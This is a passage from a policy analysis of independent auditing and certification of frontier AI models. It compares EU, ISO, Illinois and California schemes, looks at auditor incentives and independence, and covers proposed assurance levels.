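The provider can generally choose any notified body designated for the work, and pays its fee. But if the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it, so the provider has no choice of assessor. Certificates for listed uses last up to four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

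These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the harmonised standards were late. Without those standards, more biometric providers would need a notified body.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

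The Act treats general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks, but they do not need a certificate. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

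Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and did not find one. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

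Both exceptions are reasonable while good testers are scarce, but the developer is the first to judge whether each one applies. It has a reason to describe a new model as similar to an old one, much as Philippine importers had a reason to keep shipments just under the inspection limit. It also decides whether the evaluators who answered its call were good enough.

While experts were still drafting the code, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposed that national authorities accredit evaluators. The code describes the qualifications an evaluator needs but does not create a body to confirm them.

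The EU's AI Office could supply the missing check. The Act lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British and American institutes began with far less power. Whether the EU's powers raise q, the chance of catching a false pass, depends on how often the AI Office repeats other people's tests.

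### What an ISO certificate covers

A company can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The certifier examines whether the company has AI policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and audits itself, but does not measure any model's capabilities. A developer could hold a valid certificate while selling a model that can break into computer networks, as long as it had followed its own procedures for that risk.

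A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for organisations that audit management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time they need for an audit. The company chooses and pays its certifier. Certificates normally run for three years, with yearly visits.

This can reveal that a company has no real process for managing AI. Expecting more would be a mistake, since PIP also had an approved quality system.

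### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the act's audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

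The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls, and identifies material deviations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as checking companies against their own standards. If a developer promises not to release a model that can solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks, then releases one that solves 60 percent, the auditor should report it. If the developer had set its threshold at 90 percent, the same release would comply, because the law requires developers to set thresholds but does not specify what they should be.

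Such an audit is still useful. An auditor could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping some of its commitments to pause, but could find out whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, who approved a release and whether anyone overruled the safety staff. These questions about records and decisions are easier to answer reliably than whether a model lacks a dangerous ability.

The engrossed bill, an intermediate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also gave the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer had published. The developer could require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and could forbid copying. The lead auditor had to sign the report.

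Under the same bill, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The fee could not depend on the findings, so the developer could not pay a bonus for a good report. But the auditor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year, which was the problem in Gujarat.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these apply to developers, not auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the law creates no licence, certification or registry for auditors, and no board to discipline them. An auditor that gives a false pass therefore has no licence that could be revoked, though it may lose its reputation and some clients.

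Another weakness is timing, since a model released the day after one audit may wait almost a year for the next. If releases are spread evenly over the year, the average wait is six months. By then, if the recent pattern in cybersecurity holds, anyone may be able to download a similarly capable model. The developer must publish its own risk assessment by the day of release, but the auditor does not have to see it first.

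California and New York had already passed laws on frontier models. Cooley notes that neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act nor New York's amended RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Under both laws, developers must publish how they manage risk, including how they use outside assessors. A developer could comply by reporting that it uses very little outside assessment.

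### California's registry and verification organisations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two companion laws on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes them as establishing a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry for AI auditors.

The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether its operations or management depend on the companies it assesses. An arrangement like METR's at Anthropic, where the evaluators work on the company's computers, could have trouble meeting that last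 criterion.

A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for reasons that include misleading audit reports and conflicts of interest. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It does not have to report how many companies it assessed or how many did badly, so the state could miss the kind of suspicious pattern that exposed the Madagascan customs inspectors.

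AB 1405, the second law, requires a registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. Illinois has no comparable system.

Legislators weakened the bills as they amended them. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, though it also includes a general ban on relationships that would impair their independence. An auditor can therefore apply for a job at the company soon after giving it a favourable report.

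SB 813 changed more before it became law. As late as June, it would have set up a commission to write safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. In the final law, an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Auditing a company's controls is easier than auditing its models, but the change made California's audits more like ISO certification.

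SB 813 is voluntary. Under its terms, no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

### A certificate as a legal defence

The first version of SB 813 offered developers legal protection to persuade them to volunteer for certification. If a certified model injured somebody, the developer could have used the certification as an affirmative defence, which would have let it escape liability even if the rest of the claim succeeded. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law contains neither protection. Under it, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

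The original offer would have made lenient certifiers very valuable to developers. Suppose a developer sees a 1 percent chance that its model will cause harm costing it $2 billion in damages, an expected cost of $20 million. A certificate that removed all of that liability would be worth up to $20 million to the developer, while the audit might cost $1 million. With up to twenty times the fee at stake, the developer could look for another certifier if the first one hesitated. The legal defence would have raised B, the certifier's gain from a false pass, without raising q or L.

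The scheme would have left injured people to bear the losses from a bad certificate. The women with PIP implants could at least sue the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A scheme that shields the developer from liability needs to give injured people a similar claim against the certifier, but the summaries of the early versions mention none.

The final wording is much safer but a little odd. It makes the fact of the audit relevant rather than its result, so a developer might cite an audit it did badly in, though the other side would presumably then present the findings. Dropping the shield also gives developers less reason to volunteer, and the scheme may have few customers unless insurers or large buyers start asking for certificates.

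### Proposals elsewhere

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have drafted a Great American AI Act. The act, a discussion draft as of July, would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia's SB 384 only directs state officials to study whether such a system would work.

Dario Amodei has called for stronger requirements than any of these laws impose. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. His company's accompanying framework would let evaluators publish criticism freely as long as they left out confidential information,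 but the developer would still hire them.

### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws defines how thorough an audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves and what it could have missed. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026, which for the top two levels assumed that serious investment would begin soon.

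| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
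| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything it cannot test directly. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, it may examine any process or decision. AAL-4 is for situations where the company might be actively cheating, such as under a treaty between the United States and China. It uses several separately chosen teams. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal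 for the leading companies.

Audits look affordable even for a company that only just meets Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of its revenue, and $5 million a year would take 1 percent, roughly what inspection firms charged on the value of imports. Brundage and colleagues stress that the estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies of that size, and a shortage of qualified people may be a bigger one.

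They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. An audit can miss risks even if nobody hid them on purpose. An auditor may approve the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company, as OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face. A model may be harmless until somebody connects it to new tools. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

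For the same reason, they want certificates to expire. Each would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed materially. There is no agreed definition of a material change yet. If it is too strict, a developer that updates its model every week will never have a valid certificate, but if it is too loose, certificates will remain valid even after the models they describe have been replaced.

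### Keeping the auditor independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more detailed safeguards for independence than any of the American laws. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for easy terms. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

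Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. In other industries, the warning level is typically 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Staying below that level may be impossible for AI auditors because there are so few frontier developers. A specialist firm with five equal clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

Deciding who pays the auditors is the hardest part. They acknowledge that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. But they require money from another source only at AAL-3, and they accept lighter independence rules at AAL-1. This seems the wrong way round, because a short, cheap audit that relies on the client's statements is the easiest kind to do badly without anyone noticing, as the $200 audit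 reports in Gujarat showed. A central pool of money to pay auditors would be useful at every level.

They would put an "auditor of auditors" above the whole system, modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The new body could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's credentials, which would raise both q and L.

Many of the paper's contributors have an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that assess AI or might be paid to, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Another works for Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Being listed as a contributor did not mean endorsing every claim. The contributors' experience makes the practical detail more credible, but potential auditors are likely to favour more auditing, so their arguments about demand for audits deserve more suspicion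 than their advice on method.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Back-checks | Assessor's risk after a false pass | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | Usually the provider | Provider | Authorities may test products | Loss of designation | New assessment after a substantial change |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Not fixed | AI Office may test models | No set penalty | Developer monitors, with some outside access |
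| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company | Company | None required | Loss of accreditation | Yearly visits |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | None required | No licence to lose | Yearly audit |
| California | Developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | None required | Loss of designation or registration | Nothing required |
| AAL-3 (proposal) | Not settled | Someone else | Oversight body may inspect the audit | Loss of credentials | Continuous monitoring |

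The back-check column is the most worrying. In Europe an authority may repeat a test, and elsewhere nobody has to. California can revoke an auditor's registration for a misleading report, but only if it learns the report was misleading. Public complaints are a poor way to find out, as the breast-implant case showed.

### Why use private assessors at all?

Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments to assess AI because they may lack the expertise, staff and speed. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, told the committee that independent experts can "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic group that supported both California bills, called the framework thoughtful and durable.

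The strongest argument for private auditors is that frontier testing needs people whom AI companies will pay far more than a government can. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a public institute could test all of them, as Britain's institute already tries to do. The need for adaptability supports flexible standards more than it supports private auditors, since a government institute can also rewrite its tests.

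Supporters often compare AI auditing to accountancy. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because companies also pay their financial auditors, who got a strong supervisor only after Enron collapsed. Accountants also have long-established rules about what a correct set of books looks like, while AI auditors have no equivalent.

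The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group, doubts that the measurements are ready. In CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy write that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Early versions of SB 813 show how that might happen.

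Paper compliance is a danger even with an honest auditor. Cooley tells developers that an audit report could become a road map for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Although this is ordinary legal advice, a developer that follows it too eagerly will write less down, leaving the auditor with fewer records to examine.

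Tlaie and Farrell accept that the evaluation industry is immature but see that as a reason to start now, because early decisions will shape later norms. They suggest beginning with the most powerful models and the riskiest uses. Their argument for starting now is persuasive for audits of records and promises, which auditors can already do competently. It is weaker for certificates that a model lacks some ability, because a bad early standard could also become the norm.

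California's statute sets only the minimum that the Government Operations Agency must consider when it decides who qualifies as a verification organisation. The agency could improve on that minimum by asking these organisations to let a second team repeat a random sample of their work. It has until January 2028 to write that rule.
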